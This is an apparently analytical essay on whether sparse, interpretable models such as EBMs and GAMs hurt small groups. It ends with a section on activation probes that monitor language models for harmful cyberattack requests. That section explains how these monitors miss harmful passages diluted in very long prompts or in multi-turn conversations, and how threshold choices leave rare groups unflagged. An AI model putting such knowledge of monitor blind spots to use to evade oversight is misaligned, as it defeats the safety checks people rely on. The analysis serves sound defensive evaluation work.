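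Density also cannot show whether a model has learned a rare feature, because it is based on total error. In the earlier example, ten common features each offer a gain of 225 and a rare one offers 17.9. A model that learned the ten common effects and ignored the rare one would have a density of about 45.5, and learning the rare effect perfectly would raise this only to 45.8. A low density is a reason to check small groups, but a model with a high density may still serve them poorly.

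One of the 17 features in the MIMIC-II models records whether a patient has AIDS. The EBM learned that AIDS lowers the risk of death, while EBM-BF and FLAM gave it no effect. For age, oxygen absorption and blood pressure, which apply to every patient, EBM-BF learned curves similar to the EBM's. The two models had AUCs of 83.3 and 83.4, so their average accuracy did not reveal that they disagreed about patients with AIDS.

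It is unclear which of them was right. A lower risk of death for AIDS patients is surprising, and Chang and colleagues do not report the loss for this group separately. The choice can also depend on arbitrary details of training. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that changing the random seed or learning rate of a boosted model can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated features with hardly any change in accuracy.

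### Losses for small racial groups

To find out whether sparsity affects predictions for minorities, Chang and colleagues compared the losses of the greedy and cyclic EBMs within racial groups on COMPAS and Adult. A positive figure here means that the greedy model did worse:

| Dataset and group | People in the dataset | Change in loss with greedy training |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | +0.49% |
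| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | +6.48% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | −2.26% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | +5.27% |
| Adult, Indian/Eskimo | 311 | +7.13% |
| Adult, Other | 271 | +19.05% |

The sample of 31 Asian defendants is too small to support the predicted pattern, although the result resembles it, with almost no change overall and a much larger one in this small group. Suppose the loss is log-loss and averages 0.6 per person, slightly better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. The total for the 31 defendants is then 18.6, and 6.48% of that is 1.2. A single defendant can produce this difference if the cyclic model gave a 50% probability to what that person actually did and the greedy model gave it 15%. If the change were spread evenly, the probability given to each defendant's true outcome would be 53% instead of 55%.

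The figure for Native Americans is even less reliable. A change from 50% to 58% for one of the 11 defendants would account for all of it. The difference is also in the opposite direction, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model did better for this group. When two models differ only by chance, the smallest groups tend to show the largest differences, some in each direction. The two smallest groups in COMPAS fit this pattern well. The comparison also leaves out 509 defendants, apparently the Hispanic ones, who would have been a much larger minority group to check.

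Chang and colleagues give standard deviations for their AUCs but no intervals for the group losses. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, note that measuring the uncertainty of an EBM's curves has meant retraining the model on many resampled datasets. They derive a less computationally intensive method that averages the trees instead of adding them up. This method could show how well the data determine the score for Asian defendants. A group's loss would still need its own interval, because it also depends on which members of the group are in the test set.

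Chang and colleagues also do not say whether they calculated the group losses from test data only, and the group sizes they print are counts for the whole dataset. If they used only test cases, each test set contained four or five Asian defendants on average and one or two Native Americans. With five random splits, each person has a 44% chance of never being in a test set, so about 14 of the 31 Asian defendants would never have been tested. If they included training cases, the comparison favours the cyclic EBM, because a model that spreads its weight over more features can fit its training cases more closely, including their noise. Its losses on small groups would then look better even if its predictions for new people were not.

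EBM, XGB, splines, FLAM and logistic regression all gave the same direction of effect for each race in COMPAS, but their estimates of its size differed most for Asian defendants. XGB and FLAM gave a small effect and the others a large one. XGB had an AUC of 74.5, FLAM 74.2 and the EBM 74.3, so accuracy cannot show which size is right.

The groups in the Adult dataset are about ten times larger, but the greedy model was worse for everyone in it. A 5.27% rise in loss in every group would explain most of the 7.13% rise for the Indian/Eskimo category, leaving an excess of about 1.8%. The excess for "Other" would be larger, at about 13%, but a test set would contain only about 41 of these people.

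On Adult, the two models had nearly equal AUCs of 93.0 and 92.8. AUC depends only on how a model orders people, so the greedy model seems to have ranked people almost as well while assigning them worse probabilities. This could explain the overall rise in loss, and it could raise the loss in any group even if the model had not neglected a feature that mattered for that group.

### Removing race from the model

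Chang and colleagues also found that removing the race feature from the cyclic EBM for the Adult dataset raised the overall loss by 0.15% and the loss for the Indian/Eskimo category by 5.61%.

This is cleaner evidence than the comparison of greedy and cyclic training, because the two models are trained the same way and differ only in one missing feature. Switching to greedy steps changes how the model learns every curve, so a group's loss can rise for many reasons. Removing the feature hardly changes the overall loss, so the second model is not simply worse for everyone. The category makes up slightly less than 1% of the dataset, but if its original loss was about average, it accounts for roughly a third of the total increase.

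The ablation still has no interval, and the uncertainty about test data applies to it too. It shows what can happen when a model has no access to a feature, whereas a greedy model usually gives a weak feature less influence and may not drop it entirely. The 5.61% is therefore an example of the harm from dropping a feature, and sparse training in general could do less harm.

The ablation is the more useful result for a developer, because organisations deliberately remove race. An organisation that does so hoping to treat everyone alike could see the overall loss rise by 0.15% and conclude that the change did no harm.

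### Accurate models with wrong curves

The other half of the study examines data fidelity, Chang and colleagues' term for how well a model's curves match the patterns in the data. On the intensive-care records, the spline smoothed over the oxygen drop at 332 and the blood-pressure dips, and had an AUC of 82.8. The EBM captured both patterns and had an AUC of 83.4. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.9, so someone comparing only the AUCs would not notice that the spline had missed these patterns.

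Splines can also produce false effects where there are few cases. In the COMPAS data, the effect of a defendant's length of stay in jail levels off after about 350 days in EBM and XGB. In the spline model, it keeps rising until it adds about 10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of reoffending by more than 20,000. Very few defendants have stays that long, so the spline's AUC still equalled the EBM's.

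To measure fidelity on real data, Chang and colleagues trained each kind of model on five random halves of the training set, averaged the five predictions for each case, and measured the error of that average. Averaging cancels much of the error from any particular sample, leaving the method's consistent error and the noise in the outcomes. XGB ranked best, followed by FLAM. EBM-BF had high error on this measure but varied little between samples. A model that drops the same weak features every time would behave this way, although the result does not identify the features.

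In a second test, the researchers fitted a GAM to real data, used its predictions to generate new outcomes, and checked how closely other GAMs recovered its curves. They used five different GAMs as generators because each method recovers curves of its own type best. Each method's score is its worst result across the five generators, on a scale where the best method gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

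Averaged over six datasets, FLAM scored 53.8, XGB 52.2, the cyclic EBM 38.1, splines 35.1 and the greedy EBM (EBM-BF) 22.8. The greedy EBM did worse than the cyclic one, which fits the sparsity argument. But FLAM came first despite having the second-lowest feature density of the seven GAMs in the table, so a sparse method can recover the true curves relatively well, at least when every case counts equally. The score adds up the curve errors over the whole dataset, so a large error for 31 people would barely affect it.

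Chang and colleagues also compared each method's rank on accuracy with its rank on fidelity across the 30 generated datasets. Splines ranked an average of 1.22 places lower on fidelity than on accuracy, compared with 0.47 for the EBM. The gap for splines was largest when the true curves had jumps. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of correct curves for splines than for EBMs. A developer who expects thresholds or filled-in missing values in the data has reason to fit a tree-based GAM as well and compare the two.

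### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the group losses as of late 2026. One would be valuable, partly because Chang did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, which developed the EBM, and Caruana helped create both the method and the study. Today's default EBM also differs from both versions in the study.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, repeat several of the findings about curves without rerunning the experiments. Their own test supports the point that models using different features can be about equally accurate. They generated data with seven correlated features and trained neural-network GAMs on different subsets. A model with the three features that directly affected the outcome had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a correlated feature raised the error only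 to 0.539.

By contrast, *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes EBMs as "particularly well suited to capture the effects of rare observations". The paper attributes this to the algorithm taking features in turn. That agrees with the reasoning behind the cyclic EBM, but it is no substitute for measuring the error on rare policyholders.

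Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, searched for EBM settings on Adult that would keep AUC high while predicting high income at similar rates for men and women. AUC went from 0.929 to 0.928, while the importance of sex in the model fell from 0.437 to 0.140, dropping from fourth place to tenth. Of the 1,960 high earners in the test data, the model found 1,275, down from 1,314. The search varied many settings, including the balance between greedy and cyclic steps, so the change cannot be attributed to any one of them. The paper does not report losses for men and women separately, so it is unclear which group was affected more.

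In *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) ran the closest recent test of whether using few features harms particular groups. They chose six features for all groups to share, then trained a separate model for each group on those features. They compared ordinary selection, which pools everyone's data, with their own method, PopFS, which gives more weight to groups that benefit least. They measured each group's gain, which is how much the six features reduced its squared error compared with predicting the same value for everyone.

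On Adult, with groups defined by race and sex, pooled selection hardly hurt the worst-off group. That group's gain was 0.020 when the lasso chose the features and 0.021 with PopFS, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adult has only 14 features, so six may cover most of what matters for any group.

The result was very different when Lyu and colleagues predicted Covid hospital admissions in 43 American states from 2,110 candidate features based on internet searches. Features chosen by pooled XGBoost gave an average gain of 0.617 but no gain in the worst-off state. Features chosen by PopFS gave an average gain of 0.731 and a gain of 0.333 in the worst-off state. With pooled lasso selection, the gain in the worst-off state was 0.257, so the harm depended heavily on how the features were chosen as well as on how many there were.

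Each group had its own model, so this experiment measures only the loss caused by missing features. A single GAM must also fit every group with the same curves, so the small difference on Adult does not show that a shared sparse model would be equally harmless there.

Results can also change with the definition of harm. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) searched for the scoring rules most favourable to women among reasonably accurate rules trained on 500 people from Adult. Even these rules, when they had fewer than 20 non-zero coefficients, on average predicted high income more often for men. But when they compared recall, the share of actual high earners a rule correctly identifies, they found equally sparse rules that favoured women.

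## Whether simplicity must cost minority groups accuracy

Whether sparse models harmed small groups in these experiments depended on the dataset, the training method and the definition of harm. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved more generally that, for any model in a broad class of simple models, some more complex model does better both overall and for a disadvantaged group. Their definitions of "simple" and "better" are narrower than the everyday ones, and these definitions determine which classifiers the result covers.

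### Models that average over cells

An institution ranks applicants for a limited number of places, such as jobs, loans or college admissions. Each applicant has a set of yes/no features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true value to the institution is a function f of the features alone, so two applicants with the same features have the same value whatever their group. Group D is worse off because fewer of its members have the features that lead to high values. Formally, the disadvantage condition requires that whenever one combination of features has a higher value than another, it also has a higher ratio of A members to D members.

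A simple model in this framework sorts applicants into cells and gives each applicant their cell's average value. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as in "has a degree and no criminal record". The leaves of a short decision tree are cells. Deleting some features and averaging over everyone who matches on the others also produces cells. The simplification is non-trivial if at least one cell mixes applicants with different true values.

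The institution admits people from the highest cell down until the places run out. Efficiency is the average true value of the people it admits, and equity is the share of them in group D. One model strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every possible number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every non-trivial simple model, another model is strictly better on both efficiency and equity. They also proved that if a non-trivial simple model ignores group membership, splitting its cells (the sets of people it scores alike) by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. An institution that cares only about efficiency therefore has a reason to use group membership against the disadvantaged group, even though membership has no effect on anyone's true value.

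Their own illustration is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 applicants are alike in every other feature, so they all fall into one cell. Group A has 80 of them, 40 with strong essays, and group D has 20, 5 with strong essays. A strong applicant is worth 2 and a weak one 1. There are 8 A members per D member among the strong applicants and about 2.7 among the weak ones, so the disadvantage condition holds. The cell average is (45 × 2 + 55 × 1) / 100 = 1.45. If the college has 50 places and chooses at random within a cell, four possible rules give these results:

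| Rule | Cells, from the top | Efficiency | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the essays | all 100 (1.45) | 1.45 | 20% |
| Separate D's strong applicants | 5 from D (2), the other 95 (1.42) | 1.48 | 24% |
| Split by group | 80 from A (1.5), 20 from D (1.25) | 1.50 | 0% |
| Read every essay | 45 strong (2), 55 weak (1) | 1.90 | 13% |

Giving group D's five strong writers their own cell improves both measures. Splitting applicants by group ranks everyone in A above everyone in D, so those five rank below A's 40 weak writers.

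Reading every essay is by far the most efficient rule, but it reduces D's share. No rule that ignores group membership can improve both efficiency and D's share here, because D makes up 11% of the strong applicants and 27% of the weak ones, so admitting more strong applicants means admitting fewer people from D. Under the rule that improves both, the college reads only D's essays and leaves A's 40 strong writers in a cell with weak ones.

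The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the most accurate model is best for the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which ranking by true value admits a smaller share of that group than a simple rule does. They defend using group membership by arguing that it is often legal, for instance when the group is people from poorer areas, and that lawmakers should know what would be lost under a ban. A developer barred from using group membership may be unable to make the improvement.

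Equity in this sense also differs from accuracy. The rule that ignores essays gives every D member a score of 1.45, although their true average is 1.25. It overrates the group on average but underrates each of its five strongest members by 0.55.

The incentive to use group membership can be strong when a model can use only a few features. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, applicants are worth 1 if they have at least two of three qualifications, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each member of group A has a 90% chance of having each qualification, each member of group D has a 10% chance, and the groups are the same size. If there are places for half the applicants and they are selected on any one qualification, 91% of those admitted are worth 1. Selecting on group membership alone raises this to 97%. The best one-feature model would therefore use group membership, the only feature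 that doesn't affect an applicant's value.

Something similar may happen when people make the decisions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the rules took effect, and one of the main interpretations is that employers relied more on race when they couldn't ask about records.

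### What the theorems leave out

The disadvantage condition is demanding because it must hold for every pair of feature combinations, so a lower average for D is not enough. In a counterexample with two features, A's average value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174. But D has the higher average both among people who have the first feature (0.825 versus 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.05 versus 0.047). This reversal within every subgroup is an example of Simpson's paradox. In this case, if the institution uses a model with only the first feature, splitting the model's cells by group makes it both more efficient and more equitable. Real datasets with hundreds of feature combinations are unlikely to meet the condition exactly, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open how far it could be relaxed.

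The improved model may also be impractical. The proof splits a small piece off a cell, for example by moving some of D's most valuable members up or some of A's least valuable members down. In some cases the only improvement is a lottery that ranks some applicants above others with the same features and group.

A GAM that uses every feature falls outside the definition of a simple model because it can give a different score to every combination of feature values, so it doesn't average over cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explicitly make this point about linear models, and they leave open whether their results extend to such models. A GAM that drops a feature comes closer, because it gives the same score to people who differ only in that feature. But the score comes from the best-fitting sum of curves and may not equal the average value of the people who receive it.

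The theorems also assume that people are competing for something scarce. A monitor that flags every answer scoring above a threshold has no fixed number of places to fill, so little follows from the theorems about its recall on a rare kind of harmful answer.

### Learning from a single example

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) examines accuracy directly, using a theory in which data come from many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed in different conditions. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution is long-tailed. Many of the rare ones appear exactly once in a training set.

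A model memorises an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but would probably get it wrong if trained only on the others. Suppose a subpopulation appears once among n training examples. If its true frequency is about 1/n, memorising the label could improve predictions for about one in n future cases. If it is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, memorising the label has little effect. One example is not enough to distinguish these situations, so a learning method has to memorise labels in both to do well on the subpopulations frequent enough to matter.

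Feldman considered 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these that a model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error rate, where n is the number of training examples. If the model fits none of them, its error rate rises by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, or about 7 after allowing for correct guesses among ten classes. The best possible error rate in this setting is about 15%, so the error would rise by almost half, and the increase would come from rare subpopulations.

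Penalties on complexity and minimum leaf sizes exist largely to prevent this kind of memorising. A default EBM cannot give a single case its own leaf. The selection threshold described earlier is stricter, since it can exclude a group with a dozen members. Feldman argues that such limits on memorisation explain why compressing a model or protecting the privacy of its training data tends to reduce accuracy most for rare groups.

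The argument requires that other examples do not reveal the label and that the observed label is probably right. Both conditions are plausible for photographs of unusual birds, but much less so for reoffending or loan defaults, where people with identical records often have different outcomes and one person's outcome is weak evidence about the next. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports a later proof that learners must memorise such single examples, but adds that it is unclear how well these results carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

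### Readable models that match complex ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, where logistic regression and short lists of rules often do as well as neural networks. In one of Rudin's examples, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. In another, a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data produced larger gains.

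In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of model on loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. A readable two-layer additive model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. Each figure varied by about two points between test sets, so the models were roughly equally accurate.

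This is good evidence that readable models need not lose accuracy on average, but weak evidence about minority groups, because errors on a small group barely change the average. The training objective that Rudin recommends for rule lists and trees also penalizes each rule, so a penalty of 0.01 excludes any rule that changes predictions for fewer than 1% of cases.

### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation for why accurate readable models exist also suggests how a simple model might avoid harming a minority. The explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. When outcomes are noisy, the data cannot clearly separate good models from slightly better ones, so the set tends to be large. If, for most complex models, a simpler model makes nearly the same predictions, then a large set is likely to contain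 some simple models.

The models in the set can treat a small group very differently. If two models do equally well on everyone else, and their overall error rates differ by the tolerance ε, then their error rates on a group that makes up a share s of cases differ by ε/s. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a group that makes up 2% of cases, the difference is 50 points. The set may therefore contain one simple model that works for the group and another that fails most of its members. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that developers need to look for the fairer models deliberately, because choosing arbitrarily among equally accurate ones doesn't reliably find them.

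A strict limit on size can remove those models from the set. Langlade and colleagues measured this with scoring rules that predict credit card defaults in Taiwan. They set the tolerance at 5% of the gap between the best rule's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. With up to 15 non-zero coefficients, the rules ranged from predicting default 18.5 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 7.7 points more often for men. With at most nine, they predicted it 1.7 to 9.8 points more often for women. The stricter limit excluded the rules with the largest gaps against women and, on average, every rule that predicted default more often for men.

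The 1.7 is an average over five training samples of 500 people, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so some samples may well have allowed a nine-coefficient rule that favoured women. The figures also measure how often rules predict default rather than how accurate they are, and women are not a rare group. The experiment does show that limiting a readable model's size can remove options that a larger one would have.

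How much a size limit narrows the range depends on the form of the model. Langlade and colleagues repeated the test with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin. With at most seven nodes, the range ran from 28.0 points against women to 20.0 against men. With at most four, it was almost the same, from 27.3 against women to 19.7 against men. But each node in these diagrams can combine several features, so a four-node diagram may be harder to read than a scoring rule with nine coefficients.

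### Model size and the worst-off group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found evidence that making models larger can hurt accuracy on rare groups, which suggests that simplicity is not the main problem. They trained image classifiers of different sizes on data with a misleading cue, giving rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background usually reveals the answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare.

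On CelebA, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, while networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly had worst-group error rates above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error rate of 26.6%, while every model that fitted the training data perfectly had a rate of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

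Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how much each model could memorise. A large model could use the background to classify most birds and memorise the few exceptions. A small model could not memorise the exceptions, and the extra weight on them increased the penalty for misclassifying them, so it had to learn to recognise the birds themselves.

This seems to contradict Feldman, who argues that memorising helps rare groups, but the two analyses make different assumptions about what a classifier learns from a memorised example. Feldman assumes that getting one member of a subpopulation right makes the classifier more likely to get the others right. In Sagawa and colleagues' theoretical model, memorisation relies on random details of each training example, so it doesn't help with new members of the group.

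Even in the 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues, model size only partly explained the high error on the worst group. When minority groups were given no extra weight in training, models of every size did badly on the worst group. When the researchers instead discarded examples until all groups were equally large, larger models did better. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all of it, and their average errors were about the same.

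Later experiments were more favourable to large models. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used ordinary training without group labels and found that larger networks did no worse on the worst group. Among networks already trained on other data, larger ones did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and in MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, also found that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only when the researchers balanced the classes suitably. For example, discarding landbirds until the two classes were equal in size lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, because it also discarded most of the few landbirds photographed against water.

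None of these experiments included a model that a person could read. On Waterbirds, even the small models in the 2020 study were logistic regressions on random combinations of a neural network's outputs, so they resemble activation probes more than GAMs. The results still weaken the general claim that small models are safer for minority groups. For images and text, a large pretrained model now seems the better starting point, provided the developer checks its accuracy on the worst-performing group as well as its average accuracy.

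## Simple classifiers as monitors of AI systems

An activation probe gets much of its accuracy from the large pretrained model whose activations it reads, but it can still miss rare kinds of cases. Unlike a GAM, it has to combine the activations of many tokens into one score, and how it combines them affects which cases it misses.

### Training a probe

A developer trains a probe in four steps:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
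2. Run them through the language model and save the activations from one layer.
3. Fit the probe's weights to minimise the log-loss on the labels.
4. Use a separate set of validation prompts to choose the threshold.

In a study published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained simple classifiers to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training prompts included 1,928 short harmful ones and 41 harmful conversations with several turns. These conversations were a rare group, at about 2% of the harmful examples.

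The training data had no very long prompts, although Gemini accepts about a million tokens. The activations for so many tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, and training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute. The validation prompts used to set the threshold were all short too.

### How averaging dilutes a short passage

The simplest probe gives every token equal weight, so 100 harmful tokens carry half the weight in a 200-token prompt but a thousandth of it in a 100,000-token prompt.

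Suppose each harmful token scores +6 on the log-odds scale, each harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags prompts with a probability above 50%. The short prompt averages +2, a probability of 88%, so the probe flags it. The long prompt averages −1.992, or 12.0%. Without the harmful passage, it would average −2, or 11.9%. Ordinary variation between prompts is far larger than this difference, so no threshold can reliably separate the long prompt with the passage from the same prompt without it. For the long prompt to reach 50%, each harmful token would have to score about +2,000.

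This is a simplification, because in a real language model a harmful passage also affects the activations of the tokens after it. But Kramár and colleagues found that the real effect was almost as severe. Their long test prompts combined a request with large amounts of computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The averaged linear probe missed 13.69% of short harmful prompts and 99.13% of long ones. (The published rates fit a test with 231 long harmful prompts, of which this probe would have caught two.)

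### Other ways to combine the tokens

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights must add up to one. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, 100 harmful tokens carry about 13% of the total weight in a 100,000-token prompt, but less than 2% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe in the study missed 87.88% of the long harmful prompts.

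Another solution is to score a prompt by its worst passage. The probe keeps a moving average that gives half the weight to the current token's score and half to the previous average, and uses the highest value the average reaches in the prompt. With the invented scores above, three harmful tokens in a row raise the moving average from −2 to +5, regardless of the prompt's length. This method reduced the linear probe's miss rate on long prompts to 1.73%, but the probe now flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts.

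The false alarms rose because a longer prompt has more places where the score can be high by chance. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. A developer who sets the threshold on short prompts will miss this problem.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It applies this rule in training as well as in use, whereas the moving-average probe learns its weights from plain averages. This may be one reason why it raised fewer false alarms. The table compares these probes with two language models that read the prompt directly:

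| Classifier | Missed, short prompts | Missed, very long prompts | Missed, several turns | False alarms, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
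| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 0.2% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short harmful prompts, but the probe missed about twice as many harmful multi-turn conversations. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of these conversations but also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's failure on them but did little for multi-turn conversations, and the probe still missed 29.34% of the harmful ones.

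The selected probe is also no longer linear, because it passes each token's activations through a small neural network before scoring them. The study's long prompts were artificial, and real ones may spread a harmful request over several passages instead of keeping it in one place.

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. Another version often did much better on the test data. With only short prompts in the validation data, this procedure could not select for performance on long ones. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might improve the selection.

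### How the threshold affects who is missed

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on the validation prompts. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, so one percentage point of these false alarms counted as much as ten points of misses. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary prompts.

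They had first given misses a weight of 1, but changed it after seeing extremely high miss rates. The selected design had these error rates under each choice:

| Type of error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| False alarms, very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
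| Missed, short prompts | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed, very long prompts | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Missed, several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |

Treating the short-prompt figures in each column as two candidate thresholds explains the difference. When misses have a weight of 5, the weighted error is 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 8.58 = 78 for the looser threshold and 94 for the stricter one, so the looser one has the lower total. When misses have a weight of 1, the totals are 44 and 27, so the stricter one does. Choosing the stricter threshold doubles the misses on short prompts and more than triples them on long ones, although the choice used only the short-prompt figures.

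A group missing from the validation data does not affect the threshold, whatever its weight. Harmless security questions had a weight of 2 in the study's final score but were not in the validation data. The people who ask them, such as students and security staff, got about ten times as many false alarms as ordinary users.

A small group within the validation data has little influence on the threshold. The study lists 8,283 ordinary validation prompts and 483 harmful ones. Suppose five of the harmful prompts are in a rare language. Missing all five raises the miss rate by about one percentage point, which adds a penalty of 5.2. Each false alarm on an ordinary prompt adds 0.6. The rule will therefore select a higher threshold that misses all five if doing so avoids at least nine false alarms.

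The weights count one percentage point of false alarms as much as ten points of misses, but they are less one-sided than they look when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million prompts, ten points of misses are 100 prompts and one point of false alarms is 9,990. The weights therefore treat one miss as equal to about 100 false alarms. But this applies to harmful prompts as a whole, and it gives no extra protection to a group of them whose scores fall just below the threshold.

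### Adding interactions between activations

Like a GAM without pairwise terms, a linear probe cannot represent a kind of harm that depends on two activations being high together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, address this with truncated polynomial classifiers. Their score starts with a linear probe and adds terms for pairs of activations, then triples, and so on up to groups of five:

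score = w0 + Σ wi·zi + Σ wij·zi·zj + ...

Here zi is one entry of the activations, averaged over the prompt. The developer fits and freezes the linear part, then the pairwise term, and so on, so the classifier can stop after any term and still give a usable score. The method builds each higher term from 64 weighted sums of the activations, raised to the second, third, fourth or fifth power, to avoid a separate weight for every combination.

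Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested these classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flags that are correct. On the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, F1 was 88.03 for the linear probe and 88.86 for the full polynomial. The full polynomial's gains over the linear probe were 0.04 points on a Qwen model, 1.24 on a Llama model and 1.35 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

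The gains for some kinds of harm are larger than these small averages. At a different layer of Gemma 3, the polynomial raised overall F1 from 86.86 to 88.50, but its accuracy was almost ten points higher than the linear probe's on two categories: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. A developer looking only at overall F1 might decide that 1.64 points didn't justify the extra complexity, without knowing that the linear probe was much weaker on these two categories.

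The polynomial doesn't solve the dilution problem, because it averages the activations over all tokens before computing any interactions. It is also hard to interpret, although an auditor can in principle calculate exactly how much each pair of activations contributes. It has 1,381,889 parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. When the prompt asked for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the strongest pairs the researchers show each added 0.005 to a score of about 18. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations have no obvious meaning to a person.

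### Probes with readable features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to give probes inputs that people can understand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature based on the texts that activate it, for example "mentions of living rooms". A probe could then use a few labelled features instead of thousands of unlabelled activations.

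*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks. Each probe was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. To see whether the probes improved on other methods, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation data, first with the probes among the options and then without them, and compared the test results.

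The researchers varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%, and the new probes gave no meaningful improvement at any point. This is good evidence that readable features don't help when positive cases are scarce. However, harmful requests make up far less than 5% of most traffic, and the study measured AUC, which doesn't show how many cases a probe misses at a strict threshold. The test also made a whole class rare, rather than a particular group within it.

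Choosing features by how much their averages differ between harmful and harmless prompts could even harm such a group. Suppose 0.5% of harmful prompts are in Thai, and one feature has a value of 10 in these prompts and zero in all others. Its average differs between harmful and harmless prompts by 0.05. A feature that is only 0.2 higher in half of all harmful prompts differs by 0.1, so it ranks above the Thai feature. Ranking the features of a GAM by their average contribution has the same problem.

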